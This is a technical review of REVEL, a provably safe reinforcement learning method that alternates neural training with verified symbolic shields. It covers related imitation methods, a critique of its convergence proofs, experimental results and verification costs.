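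Suppose REVEL splits the speed range at v = 0.5. On the slower side, the constant rule a = 4.9 can now be proved safe, because a car at 0.5 or less has a next speed between 0.48 and 1.00. On the faster side, a = 9.9 − 10v gives a next speed between 0.98 and 1.00. Each rule takes the car from its own region to a state in φ, so together they form a safe shield that matches the network exactly. Starting from rest with no disturbance, the car reaches 0.98 in two steps. Under the best single line, a = 4.9 − 5v, it needs four steps to get past 0.9.

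Zhu and colleagues split the state space when a proof failed, so that each program had fewer start states to handle. REVEL instead splits it so that the symbolic policy can imitate the trained one more closely, even though the unsplit rule already has a proof. Splitting also makes it possible to prove rules like a = 4.9, which would be unsafe in other parts of the space.

In this example the cut falls exactly where the network changes its behaviour. REVEL samples its cuts at random, so it would normally need several attempts to get near such a point. A reviewer of Anderson and colleagues' paper doubted that the approach would work when the state has many variables, because there would be many regions. For instance, halving the range of each of ten variables gives 1,024 regions. REVEL doesn't create them all, since each cut adds only one region. But ten cuts then turn a single rule into at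 most eleven, and eleven linear rules may only crudely copy a network's behaviour in ten dimensions. Another reviewer thought the piecewise linear class was a good example but too limited to be the only one.

### When the program is a poor copy

Converting a trained policy to a simpler form can lose a lot. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) shows severe losses on a pendulum task when existing methods turn a trained policy into a decision tree. Larger trees reduce the mismatch. VIPER, a well-known conversion method, learns trees with 1,000 nodes, while the trees that Marton and colleagues trained directly, without conversion, averaged 50. REVEL faces the same trade-off, because using more regions allows a closer copy but gives the verifier more pieces to prove. Unlike ordinary conversion, REVEL must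 also reject even an excellent copy if the proof fails.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the extracted program can be a poor copy of the network and still serve as a shield. They cite earlier experiments in which a robot with a linear policy learned to stand up but never learned to walk efficiently, which a well-trained network can do. They reason that a shield only has to keep the robot from falling, since the network can control the walking. This is convincing for their method, in which the network has finished training and stays in use after the program is extracted.

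It is less convincing for REVEL, because the next lift step starts a fresh network from the program and loses whatever the old network had learned that the program could not express. If the project step had returned a = 4.9 − 5v for the car with the weak engine, the next network would start by easing off too early and have to relearn that full power is safe and faster up to 0.5. Gradient training can recover this, because the network is as flexible as before, but it takes more trials in the environment. If the next projection fails to find a useful cut, the improvement is lost again.

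Poor imitation harms only performance, because the new shield has its own proof and so the next round is as safe as the last. Anderson's convergence analysis accounts for this loss by adding a projection error ε to the bound on how far the shields fall short of the best one. The final agent also loses less than the last shield does, because REVEL returns the combined policy, which keeps the last network itself instead of a program's imitation of it.

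## Why alternate between two kinds of policy, and does the process converge?

The simplest way to get a program from a neural network is to finish training the network, then fit a program to imitate it once. Two methods from 2018 do this, and their weaknesses explain why PROPEL and REVEL alternate between two kinds of policy instead.

### Imitating a network once

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) introduced Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS) and tested it in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. A DDPG network first learns to drive. NDPS then searches for a short program whose steering and acceleration match the network's. The programs switch between PID controllers, standard feedback rules that react to the current error, its recent total and its rate of change.

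The search needs the network because a small edit to a program can change its total reward drastically. When Verma and colleagues searched for high-reward programs directly, the best one took 127 seconds per lap on the easier of two tracks, and twelve hours of searching found none that could finish a race on the harder one. Programs found by imitating a network took 62 seconds per lap on the easier track and 159 on the harder one. The networks themselves took 54 and 110 seconds, so converting them to programs added much more time on the harder track.

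The states the search uses for the comparison also matter. States taken only from the network's own laps include no examples of how to recover after drifting off its line. Using only these states, NDPS found no program that could complete a lap on either track.

The remedy comes from DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the algorithm that REVEL also uses for imitation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe these steps:

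1. Run the expert, and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Train the learner to imitate those actions.
3. Run the learner, and record what the expert would have done in each state the learner reaches.
4. Add the new examples to the old ones, retrain the learner, and go back to step 3.

Without steps 3 and 4, errors can compound. Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability p in the states that the expert visits. Over n steps it can make as many as n²p mistakes, because the first one may take it to unfamiliar states where it makes more. With p = 0.001 and n = 100, that is 10 mistakes instead of the 0.1 expected if errors didn't compound. Ross and colleagues proved that DAgger's extra loss grows only in proportion to u·n·p, where p is now the error on the states collected during training and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes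 over straight afterwards. This is a big improvement when the expert can recover quickly, but the advantage disappears when a single mistake ruins the rest of the run, because u can then be as large as n.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) handles such critical states with VIPER, which converts a network into a decision tree. VIPER samples a state more often when the worst action there would greatly reduce the expected reward. The resulting trees were about a tenth the size of DAgger's and matched the network's perfect score on a version of the video game Pong. For a simpler ball-and-paddle game, a verifier found a case in which the tree lost. Bastani and colleagues made the paddle slightly longer and could then prove that the tree never loses. They also point out that DAgger's theory does not cover decision trees, because it applies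 only to convex losses and a tree's loss is not convex.

Both methods train the network without limiting it to policies that a short program can express. If the learned driving policy depends on all 29 sensors, the program can only approximate it, and neither method then searches for a policy that a program could express better.

### PROPEL's sum and REVEL's switch

PROPEL, which Verma and colleagues published a year after NDPS, trains the network as a correction to the current program. The agent acts through the sum

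h(s) = π(s) + λf(s),

where π is the program, f is the network and λ is a small number between 0 and 1. Take the car from the earlier sections, with π(v) = 4 − 5v and λ = 0.1. At speed 0.6 the program's acceleration is 1. If the network outputs 2, the car accelerates at 1.2.

The update step trains the correction f while the program π stays fixed. The project step then uses DAgger to find a new program that imitates the sum of π and f, and the next round adds a correction to that program. Every round starts from a program and moves only a little way from it, so the trained policy stays close to something a program can express. Staying close to π also makes the gradient estimates less noisy but adds some bias. PROPEL never needs the gradient of the program itself, which may not exist because adding or removing an if-statement is not a gradual change.

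A sum would not work for REVEL, because adding a correction to a safe program can make it unsafe. For example, at speed 0.9, a correction of +1.5 changes the car shield's a = −0.5 to a = 1, which could break the speed limit. Proving the sum safe would require proving a property of the network, which the switch makes unnecessary.

The switch has two disadvantages for learning. A new network with random weights hardly changes the program's actions in PROPEL, because λ is small, but it could change most of them in REVEL, which is why REVEL needs the lift step. REVEL's network also contributes nothing when the shield takes over, whereas PROPEL's contributes to every action. This second disadvantage adds an extra term to REVEL's convergence theorem.

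### The racing test

Verma and colleagues compared PROPEL with one-way imitation on five TORCS tracks, training each method 25 times per track with different random seeds. Each cell below gives the median lap time in seconds and the share of runs that ended in a crash. "None" means more than half the runs crashed.

| Track | Hand-written program | DDPG network | NDPS | PROPEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
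| G-Track | 312.92 (0%) | 78.82 (24%) | 108.25 (24%) | 93.67 (4%) |
| E-Road | 322.59 (0%) | 89.71 (28%) | 126.80 (28%) | 119.17 (4%) |
| Aalborg | 244.19 (0%) | 101.06 (40%) | 163.25 (40%) | 147.28 (12%) |
| Ruudskogen | 340.29 (0%) | none (68%) | none (68%) | 124.58 (16%) |
| Alpine-2 | 402.89 (0%) | none (92%) | none (92%) | 256.59 (16%) |

PROPEL was faster than NDPS and crashed less on every track. A version of PROPEL that produces decision trees also beat VIPER on every track, although it was less than a second faster per lap on Aalborg.

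These results do not show how much of the gain comes from alternating. NDPS has the same crash rates as the DDPG networks it imitates, so its crashes seem to come from those networks. PROPEL started from the hand-written program in the table, which is very slow but never crashes. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from DDPG networks instead, it too failed on several tracks. The lap times also partly reflect crashes, because a crash counts as an infinite lap time. On G-Track, six of the 25 NDPS seeds crashed, so its median lap time is that of the 13th fastest of 19 finishers.

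The stronger evidence for alternating is that PROPEL improved on its hand-written starting program. On G-Track, it cut the lap time from 313 seconds to 94, and its programs' lap times kept falling over successive rounds. One-way imitation cannot build on a starting program in this way.

PROPEL's programs also did better than DDPG's networks on tracks they had not trained on. There are twenty ways to train on one of the five tracks and test on another. The programs typically finished in ten of these and the networks in two. If we leave out the two training tracks that most DDPG networks couldn't finish, twelve combinations remain, and the counts are five for the programs and two for the networks.

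Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs transfer better simply because they drive more slowly. They retrained DDPG networks with half as much reward for speed. Of 30 networks, 13 learned to complete the training track, with an average lap of 77 seconds instead of 54. About 70% of those 13 finished each of two new tracks, where all of the original networks had crashed. On a harder training track, only 4 of 15 networks learned to finish, but all four transferred to both test tracks. So cautious driving can explain much of the programs' advantage, though the networks were far less reliable to train. REVEL uses programs because they can be proved safe, so its case doesn't depend on this advantage.

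### Gradient descent with a return trip

The theory behind both methods treats each policy as a point in a space of policies. To add two policies, we add their actions in every state. The distance between two policies depends on how much their actions differ across states. The cost J(h) can then have a gradient even when h is a program full of if-statements, because J may still change smoothly as the actions change.

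Only some points in this space are symbolic policies. An ordinary gradient step from one of them usually produces a policy that no allowed program can express, so the algorithm must then return to the nearest symbolic policy. Mirror descent generalizes this procedure by letting the designer choose what "nearest" means.

The designer makes this choice through a bowl-shaped function R, which defines the Bregman divergence

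D_R(x, y) = R(x) − R(y) − ⟨∇R(y), x − y⟩.

The divergence is the height of R at x above the tangent to R at y. With R(x) = x²/2, x = 3 and y = 1, it is 4.5 − 0.5 − 2 = 2, half the squared distance between 3 and 1. This choice of R always gives half the squared distance, and mirror descent then becomes plain gradient descent followed by a projection. Verma and colleagues mainly used this version. Other choices of R suit other kinds of policy. For instance, if R is negative entropy, the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

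In PROPEL and REVEL, the update step corresponds to the gradient step and the project step to the return. The match is not exact, because the theory assumes one gradient step per round, while in practice both methods take many. The theory also requires the gradient over all mixed policies, while the algorithms compute it only for the neural part. Verma and colleagues show that this substitution does no harm in the limit if neural policies can approximate every policy in the space as closely as we like.

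### What the theorems promise

Let π* be the best program in the allowed class. PROPEL's theorem bounds the regret, meaning how much more the programs cost on average than π*:

E[(1/T) Σ J(π_t)] − J(π*) = O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β).

Here T is the number of rounds, not the number of time steps, and ε is the projection error, not the disturbance in the car example. The O hides constant factors. REVEL's Theorem 1, by Anderson and colleagues, makes the same claim for the shields g₁, …, g_T, with one more term:

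O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β + L_J·ζ).

| Symbol | What it measures |
|---|---|
| σ | The noise in the gradient estimates (their standard deviation) |
| T | The number of rounds of lift, update and project |
| ε | The largest distance between the program that the project step finds and the exact projection |
| β | The systematic error in estimating the neural gradient from samples |
| L_J | How quickly the gradient of the cost can change from one policy to another |
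| ζ | An upper limit on the probability that the shield overrides the network at a given step |

ζ is the most important of these for REVEL. If the shield takes over in at most 4 steps out of 100, then ζ = 0.04. SPICE, a later method that learns its model of the environment, has a similar bound.

The square root comes from choosing a good step size η. For the squared distance, PROPEL's full bound is

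D²/(ηT) + εD/η + η(σ² + L²) + βD,

where D is the largest distance between two programs and L is the steepest slope of the cost. Small steps make the first term large because progress is slow. They also make the second term large, since a projection error of a given size can undo a small step entirely. Large steps amplify the noise in the third term. Setting η = √(1/T + ε)/σ balances these effects.

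The errors ε and β neither accumulate nor shrink from round to round. If ε = 0.04, the first term of the theorem's bound never falls below 0.2σ, however long training lasts. REVEL's experiments used only five new shields per run. With T = 5, that term is about 0.45σ even if every projection is exact, so the theorem guarantees little for runs this short.

REVEL's project step does not guarantee that ε is small. In the previous section, the car's program got stuck at a = 4.4 − 4.5v instead of reaching the network's a = 9.9 − 10v. With all speeds from 0 to 1 weighted equally, the distance between these two policies is about 3.2. Verma and colleagues prove that ε shrinks as DAgger collects more runs, but they assume a convex imitation loss. To bound the gradient error in the same theorem, they also assume that the agent explores by choosing uniformly at random from a finite list of actions, but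 neither method trains this way.

### The price of an override

The term L_J·ζ comes from Lemma 1, in which Anderson and colleagues compare the gradient that REVEL computes with the one it should follow. Let X be the contribution of a single step to the true gradient, so that the true gradient is the average E[X]. Let Z be 1 when the network's action goes ahead and 0 when the shield replaces it. In an overridden step, a small change to the network's weights leaves the action as it was, so the step contributes nothing to the neural gradient. The neural gradient is therefore E[ZX], and the error is

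E[X] − E[ZX] = E[(1 − Z)X].

Anderson and colleagues split this error into two parts:

(1 − E[Z])·E[X] − Cov(Z, X).

The factor 1 − E[Z] is the probability of an override, so the first part is at most ζ times the size of the true gradient. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |Cov(Z, X)| is at most √(Var(Z)·Var(X)). Replacing Var(Z) with 1 leaves a constant c√B, where B is an upper bound on Var(X).

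This constant doesn't shrink with ζ. If the shield never acts, the true error is zero, but the bound is still c√B. The last line of the proof drops the constant and keeps only O(L_J·ζ), so the proof as printed does not establish the lemma.

The simplest repair is to bound Var(Z) better. Since Z is either 0 or 1, its variance is q(1 − q), where q is the probability of an override. This is at most ζ, so the covariance is at most √(ζB), and the error has a term of order √ζ. For ζ = 0.04, √ζ is 0.2. To halve this term, the shield has to act a quarter as often.

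A more direct argument, which doesn't need a covariance, recovers the linear term. Anderson and colleagues argue that X is bounded. If no single step contributes more than M, then E[(1 − Z)X] is at most ζM. The lemma's dependence on ζ is then correct, but with M in place of L_J. M can be very large because X includes the gradient of an action's log-probability, which involves dividing by the probability. The theorem assumes only that this probability is above some fixed δ, so M can grow in proportion to 1/δ. When large contributions are rare, √(ζB) may be the smaller bound.

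Like the original proof, both repairs leave out the network's influence on whether the shield acts. At speed 0.9, the car's monitor accepts a = 0.9 and rejects anything higher, so a tiny change in the weights can switch the action from 0.9 to −0.5. The expression E[ZX] omits this jump. The fastest policy that the monitor never corrects, a = 9.9 − 10v, is at the monitor's limit at every speed. For this policy, the computed gradient points towards slightly more acceleration, which would trigger the shield and slow the car down.

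How much this matters depends on how often the shield overrides the network. In the pendulum test by Zhu and colleagues, the shield corrected a fully trained network about once in 77,000 steps, and even the square root of that rate is only 0.004. But a car whose network proposes a = 1 at every speed needs a correction in about four steps out of seven once it is moving fast, and the bound is then nearly useless. The theorem takes ζ as given and does not show that training will make overrides rare. A network that gains from driving close to the limit may keep triggering them.

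### Is the cost convex?

Both theorems assume that J is convex. If we average two policies by taking the midpoint of their actions in every state, the value of J for the new policy is at most the average of the values for the original two. A convex function has no local minimum worse than its global minimum, so a descent method can't get stuck in one.

REVEL's obstacle2 benchmark shows how convexity can fail. A robot starts in the lower left corner and has to reach a goal in the upper right, with an unsafe box in between. One good policy goes up and then right around the box, and another goes right and then up. Their average moves diagonally into the box. If each good policy has a cost of 10, convexity requires the average policy to have a cost of at most 10, but that policy never reaches the goal safely.

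Changing the policy changes which states the agent visits, and therefore which states' costs are added up. The total cost need not be convex, even if the cost of an action in any single state is. Ross and colleagues noted the same difficulty for imitation learning in 2010. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives a small example with a finite number of states and no randomness in the environment, stated for rewards, where the corresponding property is concavity. Fazel, Ge and colleagues point out in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) that the problem is not convex even for linear dynamics with a quadratic cost, the most basic task in continuous control.

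Fazel and colleagues nevertheless proved that policy gradient methods find the best policy for that task. Their proof uses gradient dominance instead of convexity, which means that the gradient can be small only where the cost is close to the best possible. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) explains that this property, together with enough smoothness, makes the remaining error shrink by a constant factor at each step. But gradient dominance doesn't hold for the robot either. If the route on the right is slightly shorter, no small change can improve the best policy that passes on the left, so its gradient is zero even though a better policy exists.

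Verma and colleagues suggest in a footnote that randomised policies can make the set of programs convex. If a robot flips a coin once at the start to choose between two programs and then keeps to its choice, its expected cost is the average of the two programs' costs. If it flips the coin again at every step, it may switch programs partway, and its expected cost need not equal that average. *Actor-Critic based Improper Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example with five states in which the expected reward is not concave in the probabilities of choosing between fixed controllers. Randomising the choice of program therefore doesn't make the cost convex in general.

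The proof of the regret bound also relies on a property of projections that holds for convex sets. The set of safe shields isn't convex, because both routes around the box can be safe shields while their average is not. Constraints on average harm can also make the set of allowed policies nonconvex. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) gives an example, in which the objective is also nonconcave.

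Two of REVEL's assumptions contradict each other. The theorem requires the combined policies to form a vector space, so multiplying any policy by any number must give another policy in the space. It also requires the distance between any two policies to stay below a fixed limit. Multiplying a nonzero policy by a large enough number exceeds any such limit, so both conditions hold only if the space contains just the zero policy. A bounded convex set would be a natural replacement, but the robot example rules that out if every policy in the set must be safe.

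### A theorem about shields, not about the final agent

Even under ideal assumptions, Theorem 1 concerns the symbolic policies g₁, …, g_T, while REVEL returns the combined policy h, which can perform very differently. The network in h can use actions that no allowed program expresses, so h may do better than the best program g*. The theorem also doesn't rule out h doing worse, for example after a bad series of gradient steps. Because the bound is an average over rounds, it implies that at least one of the symbolic policies meets it, but not necessarily the last one.

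Even on a more modest reading, the theory shows that noisy gradients, poor projections and frequent overrides can hold the method back. It also suggests why a designer might want a less restrictive shield, since fewer overrides leave the network with more to learn from. Experiments are needed to show how close REVEL gets to the best policy on a real task.

The safety claim does not depend on any of this, because the induction proof does not involve cost. If the robot settles for the longer way round the box, it is still safe. Even if the shield overrides the network at every step, so that ζ = 1 and the network learns nothing, the agent stays out of the unsafe states for as long as the shield's proof holds.

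## How well does the method perform in experiments?

Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten simulated control tasks to find out how much a worst-case guarantee reduces performance, and whether replacing the shield during training works better than keeping the first one.

### The tasks and the competitors

- In mountain-car, an underpowered car rocks back and forth in a valley until it is fast enough to climb the hill on the right. It must not go over the hill on the left.
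- In road, road-2d, noisy-road and noisy-road-2d, a car drives to a given position without breaking a speed limit. The 2d versions have two dimensions, and the noisy ones add disturbances.
- In obstacle, obstacle2 and car-racing, a robot moves on a plane that contains an unsafe box. The box is off to the side in obstacle and directly in the way in obstacle2. In car-racing, the robot has to reach the far side of the box and come back, which makes a full loop.
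- In pendulum, the agent swings a pendulum upright while keeping its angular speed below a limit.
- In acc, short for adaptive cruise control, a car follows another as closely as possible without hitting it. The lead car changes its acceleration at random. This task comes from Fulton and Platzer, with continuous actions added.

Anderson and colleagues wrote the first shield and the piecewise linear worst-case model by hand for each task. They trained for 400,000 steps on the three tasks with a box, 200,000 on mountain-car and 100,000 on the rest. They ran every method with five random seeds.

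The experiments compared REVEL with DDPG, with a penalty for violations, and with CPO, which is designed to keep average harm below a limit. They also included a static version of REVEL that never updated its hand-written shield. This version is the most informative comparison because it has the same worst-case model and starting shield as REVEL. DDPG and CPO have neither, so any difference in safety between them and REVEL partly reflects the information designers built into each method.

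### Cost

REVEL's cost was competitive with or better than DDPG's on seven of the ten tasks and slightly worse on two. It did better than CPO on four tasks and slightly worse on two. On car-racing it beat both baselines by a wide margin. These counts are rough because Anderson and colleagues compare learning curves and give no table of final costs. They considered the baselines to have converged because performance improved by less than 2% over the last 25 episodes. That is a weak test for runs of at least 1,000 episodes, since a cost that fell by 2% every 25 episodes would more than halve over such a run.

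REVEL beat the static shield on four tasks, and by very large margins on noisy-road and mountain-car, possibly because the static shield is too cautious for these two tasks. In mountain-car, the car gains momentum by backing up the left-hand slope, which is also where the danger is. A shield that keeps the car low on that slope probably leaves it too slow to climb the other side. Noisy-road resembles the car example in the earlier sections, where a shield that leaves too much margin for disturbances keeps the car well below the speed limit.

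Anderson and colleagues claim no advantage over the static shield on the other six tasks. A fixed shield does not necessarily hurt performance when the best behaviour stays far from danger. In obstacle, for example, the shortest path to the goal never touches the box, so the shield matters only while the robot is exploring. Updating the shield takes most of the training time on eight of the ten tasks, so a designer would want some reason to expect a benefit before doing it.

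### Violations during training

The clearest difference between REVEL and the two unshielded methods is in safety. This table gives the average number of violations per training run, starting with CPO's worst task:

| Task | CPO | DDPG |
|---|---|---|
| pendulum | 9,906 | 92.4 |
| noisy-road | 8,526.4 | 1,130.4 |
| acc | 673 | 4 |
| obstacle2 | 118.6 | 96 |
| road-2d | 70.8 | 113.4 |
| car-racing | 22.4 | 4,956.2 |
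| mountain-car | 3.6 | 0 |
| obstacle | 1.0 | 12.4 |
| noisy-road-2d | 0 | 107.4 |
| road | 0 | 0 |

Each method had violations on eight tasks. On pendulum, CPO had about one violation for every ten training steps. The averages don't show how the violations were spread over the five runs. CPO's average of 3.6 on mountain-car means 18 violations in total, which could all have happened in a single run.

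CPO is designed for safe exploration, yet it had more violations than DDPG on five tasks and fewer on only four. This is partly because CPO, in this implementation, limits the average safety cost per episode. Anderson and colleagues lowered that limit from 25 to 1, but if each violation adds 1 to the safety cost, a run of 1,000 episodes can still contain 1,000 violations without exceeding it. On that assumption, CPO exceeded the limit only on noisy-road and pendulum. Its 673 violations on acc were within the limit, even though a violation in that task is a crash.

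The table has no column for REVEL because Anderson and colleagues rely on the proof instead of a count of violations, and the proof holds only if the worst-case model is correct. They based their models on the physics of the simulated environments, so the experiments provide little evidence about what happens when a model is wrong. In acc, the lead car's acceleration comes from a truncated normal distribution, so a model can include every possible value. A real driver might brake harder than the cut-off, and then the proof would not apply. Anderson and colleagues warn that inexpert users who specify the environment or the safety property badly may feel "an unwarranted sense of security."

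### What a new shield changes

Trajectories from two of the tasks show how the trained policies differ. In obstacle2, all four policies learned to go around the box, but DDPG's cut the corner and entered the unsafe region. The policy with the static shield stayed outside, but its path has a sharp bend where the shield took over. REVEL's path is smooth. CPO's policy also reached the goal safely in this example.

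In acc, every policy first accelerates to close the gap to the lead car and then slows down. The policy with the static shield slows down first. The DDPG and CPO policies brake too late or too gently and hit the lead car. REVEL's policy closes the gap faster than the static one and brakes later, but still in time.

Stopping distances can explain the later braking. Suppose the car is approaching the lead car at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, and the lead car's speed is constant. A shield that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to match speeds, so the monitor has to reject any action that would leave less room. If the project step finds a shield that brakes at 5 metres per second squared, 10 metres is enough, and the network can use the 15 metres that the first monitor ruled out.

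These trajectories illustrate the idea well but are weak evidence for it. Anderson and colleagues picked the two tasks because they are easy to draw.

### A less favourable rerun

Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reran REVEL's published code on five of the ten tasks, mainly to test a rival method, dynamic model predictive shielding (DMPS). The rerun is not fully independent, since Isil Dillig is an author of both papers.

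DMPS extends an older method, model predictive shielding (MPS), which does not compute an invariant in advance. Before each action, MPS simulates what would happen if the agent took the action and then followed a simple backup policy, such as braking to a halt. If the simulation ends in a safe resting state, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the backup policy acts. But a backup policy that can only stop may leave the agent stuck in front of an obstacle, so DMPS searches a few steps ahead for a safe action that also makes progress. REVEL and DMPS both address overcautious shields, but REVEL replaces the shield from time to time, while DMPS plans a new response whenever the shield has to step in.

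The next table gives the average return at the end of training, plus or minus the standard deviation over five seeds. Higher is better.

| Task | REVEL | MPS | DMPS | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mountain-car | 11.4 ± 34.1 | 85.1 ± 1.8 | 81.2 ± 0.3 | 9.6 ± 35.3 |
| road | 9.7 ± 16.4 | 22.7 ± 0.0 | 22.7 ± 0.0 | 22.7 ± 0.0 |
| road-2d | 11.2 ± 16.5 | 24.0 ± 0.2 | 24.0 ± 0.2 | 24.0 ± 0.0 |
| obstacle | −41.6 ± 52.7 | 8.6 ± 47.9 | 32.7 ± 0.3 | 32.8 ± 0.0 |
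| obstacle2 | 9.3 ± 21.1 | −1.8 ± 3.2 | 20.2 ± 15.2 | 33.0 ± 0.2 |

REVEL did worse than DMPS on every task and worse than CPO on four. Banerjee and colleagues write that MPS also consistently outperforms REVEL, but their own figures for obstacle2 contradict this. REVEL's results also varied widely between seeds. On road, the easiest task, the other three methods scored 22.7 with almost no variation, while REVEL averaged 9.7 with a standard deviation of 16.4, which suggests that some runs learned the task and others failed completely.

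Several differences make the comparison hard to interpret. Banerjee and colleagues considered REVEL's original cost functions non-standard and replaced them with the usual rewards for these tasks, and a method tuned for one reward can do badly with another. They also built DMPS on TD3, a later improvement of DDPG, whereas REVEL's code uses DDPG itself. TD3 without any shield also scored 22.7 on road, so the older learning algorithm may account for some of REVEL's difficulty there. MPS and DMPS assume a perfect model with no randomness, while REVEL needs only a model whose range of predictions includes what actually happens, which makes its checks more cautious.

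After training, the MPS and DMPS shields never intervened on any of the five tasks in the rerun. REVEL's shield still intervened 33.8 times per episode on obstacle2, where an episode has at most 200 steps. That is at least 17% of steps, which corresponds to ζ ≥ 0.17 in the convergence bound. Such frequent intervention also fits poorly with the smooth path that Anderson and colleagues drew for the same task, although the number of interventions varied widely between seeds. An agent can need few interventions and still perform badly. MPS had none on obstacle2 but got a negative return, presumably because its agent kept away from both the box and the goal.

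Banerjee and colleagues left out noisy-road, where updating the shield had made one of the biggest differences, and they did not run REVEL with a static shield. Their results therefore don't show whether updating the shield helps, though they do cast doubt on how reliably REVEL learns.

### Newer baselines and larger systems

No fully independent group seems to have rerun REVEL, but SPICE also uses REVEL's five tasks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) tests versions of the same tasks with random disturbances and sensor noise. It does not include REVEL in its comparison, but its results help to show whether REVEL's safety advantage depended on its old competitors, DDPG and CPO, which date from 2017 or earlier.

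Goodall's baselines included PPO-Lagrangian, which limits average harm through an adjustable penalty. On road, its trained policies had a safety probability of zero and a return of 22.9. A shielded agent scored 23.0 and was safe in every test after training, so it gave up no return to be safe. On obstacle2, PPO-Lagrangian again had a safety probability of zero but scored 34.2, compared with 22.9 for the shielded agent. CPO was much safer than PPO-Lagrangian, but its safety probability on road was 97.4%, whereas it had no violations on that task in the original REVEL experiments. These figures support Anderson and colleagues' view that methods based on average harm can fail even on simple tasks. They also suggest that how much a shield reduces return depends heavily on whether the danger is in the agent's path.

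All of these tasks are small. In Goodall's versions, the state has two variables in mountain-car and road, and four in the others. Goodall also tried Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with eleven state variables that earns a point per step for staying upright and a bonus for moving forward. The shielded agent scored exactly 1,000 points in 1,000 steps. It never fell, but only because the shield overrode the learned policy at every step. Goodall's simple backup controller could reliably balance the robot only from a tiny set of states, and nearly any action would have taken the robot out of that set.

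REVEL addresses this kind of problem by updating the shield. Anderson and colleagues' experiments show that these updates can work with a few state variables, but none of the tasks is as complex as Hopper. Verified policies are still difficult to obtain, even on small systems. *VESPA* used only two tasks, one of which was balancing a pole on a moving cart for 200 steps. After repeated retraining on the failures that its verifier found, the decision trees were proved safe for an average of at least 92.7 steps, less than half of the full task.

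## What does verification cost in each loop?

REVEL does verification work before training, at every step of training, and each time it replaces the shield. The cost of a run is roughly

C = C_model + N(c_net + c_mon) + R·c_proof

where N is the number of steps in the environment and R is the number of new shields. C_model is the one-off cost of building the worst-case model and proving the first shield safe. Each step costs c_net for simulation and network training and c_mon for the monitor's check. Finding and proving one new shield costs c_proof. With a static shield, R is 0 and the last term disappears.

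### The model and the monitor

Anderson and colleagues built their models by hand and do not report how long this took. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give a rough idea of the human effort. An expert writes a shield and proves it safe with a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof. Their four case studies, which include trains and an aircraft avoiding a collision, required proving 32 statements. The software could prove 27 of them with little or no help, and an experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour. The proofs for all four systems therefore needed perhaps five hours of expert work, not counting the time to design the models and shields.

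The monitor takes little time to run. Feng and colleagues found that shielding took 0.38 to 2.44 milliseconds per step in total, never more than 15% of training time. Most of that was spent estimating unknown quantities from sensor readings, which REVEL doesn't do. The remaining 0.05 to 0.23 milliseconds went to checking the action and, if necessary, replacing it. REVEL's check is similar, since it computes a range for the next state and compares it with φ. At 0.23 milliseconds each, 100,000 checks would take 23 seconds.

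Other methods put more of the computation into the per-step term. Model predictive shielding simulates its backup policy before every action, and SPICE solves optimisation problems at every step. They avoid computationally heavy shield updates, but the per-step computation multiplied by N is larger, and the machine can't act until that computation finishes.

### REVEL's training times

Anderson and colleagues report the times in the first three columns below. The last column divides the shield time by five, the number of new shields in a run. This calculation assumes that the reported times are totals for one run, which Anderson and colleagues do not state.

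| Task | Network updates (s) | Shield updates (s) | Shield share | Average per new shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| obstacle | 4,332 | 27,818 | 86.5% | 93 min |
| noisy-road-2d | 935 | 25,514 | 96.5% | 85 min |
| obstacle2 | 4,365 | 21,661 | 83.2% | 72 min |
| road-2d | 1,015 | 19,492 | 95.1% | 65 min |
| car-racing | 4,361 | 15,892 | 78.5% | 53 min |
| noisy-road | 962 | 12,793 | 93.0% | 43 min |
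| road | 954 | 9,401 | 90.8% | 31 min |
| mountain-car | 1,900 | 5,315 | 73.7% | 18 min |
| pendulum | 1,292 | 113 | 8.0% | 23 s |
| acc | 1,097 | 56 | 4.9% | 11 s |

Shield updates took 87% of the training time on average, excluding pendulum and acc. The network times grow with the number of steps, at 9 to 13 milliseconds per step on every task, but the shield times do not. Obstacle ran four times as many steps as noisy-road-2d, yet its shield updates took only 9% longer. This fits the formula, in which N does not multiply c_proof.

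The network column is also a rough estimate of how long training with a static shield would take. Replacing the shield made the run about 28 times as long on noisy-road-2d but only 5% longer on acc. On noisy-road and mountain-car, where new shields improved performance most, the runs were about 14 and 4 times as long, respectively.

Whether this is too much depends on the setting. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), which constructs shields from observed behaviour, reports an overhead of up to about two and a half hours and calls it acceptable because training can run outside working hours. REVEL's slowest run took 8.9 hours, so it would also finish overnight, but it was on obstacle, a very small task.

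### Was it infeasible to verify the networks?

Anderson and colleagues accept this overhead because they consider it computationally infeasible to verify networks inside the learning loop. Their evidence is that the best tools of 2020 could not verify any of their benchmark networks within half an hour. Yet REVEL's own shield updates averaged more than half an hour on seven of the ten tasks, assuming again that the table gives totals per run. On noisy-road-2d, they averaged 85 minutes, nearly three times the network verifiers' time limit.

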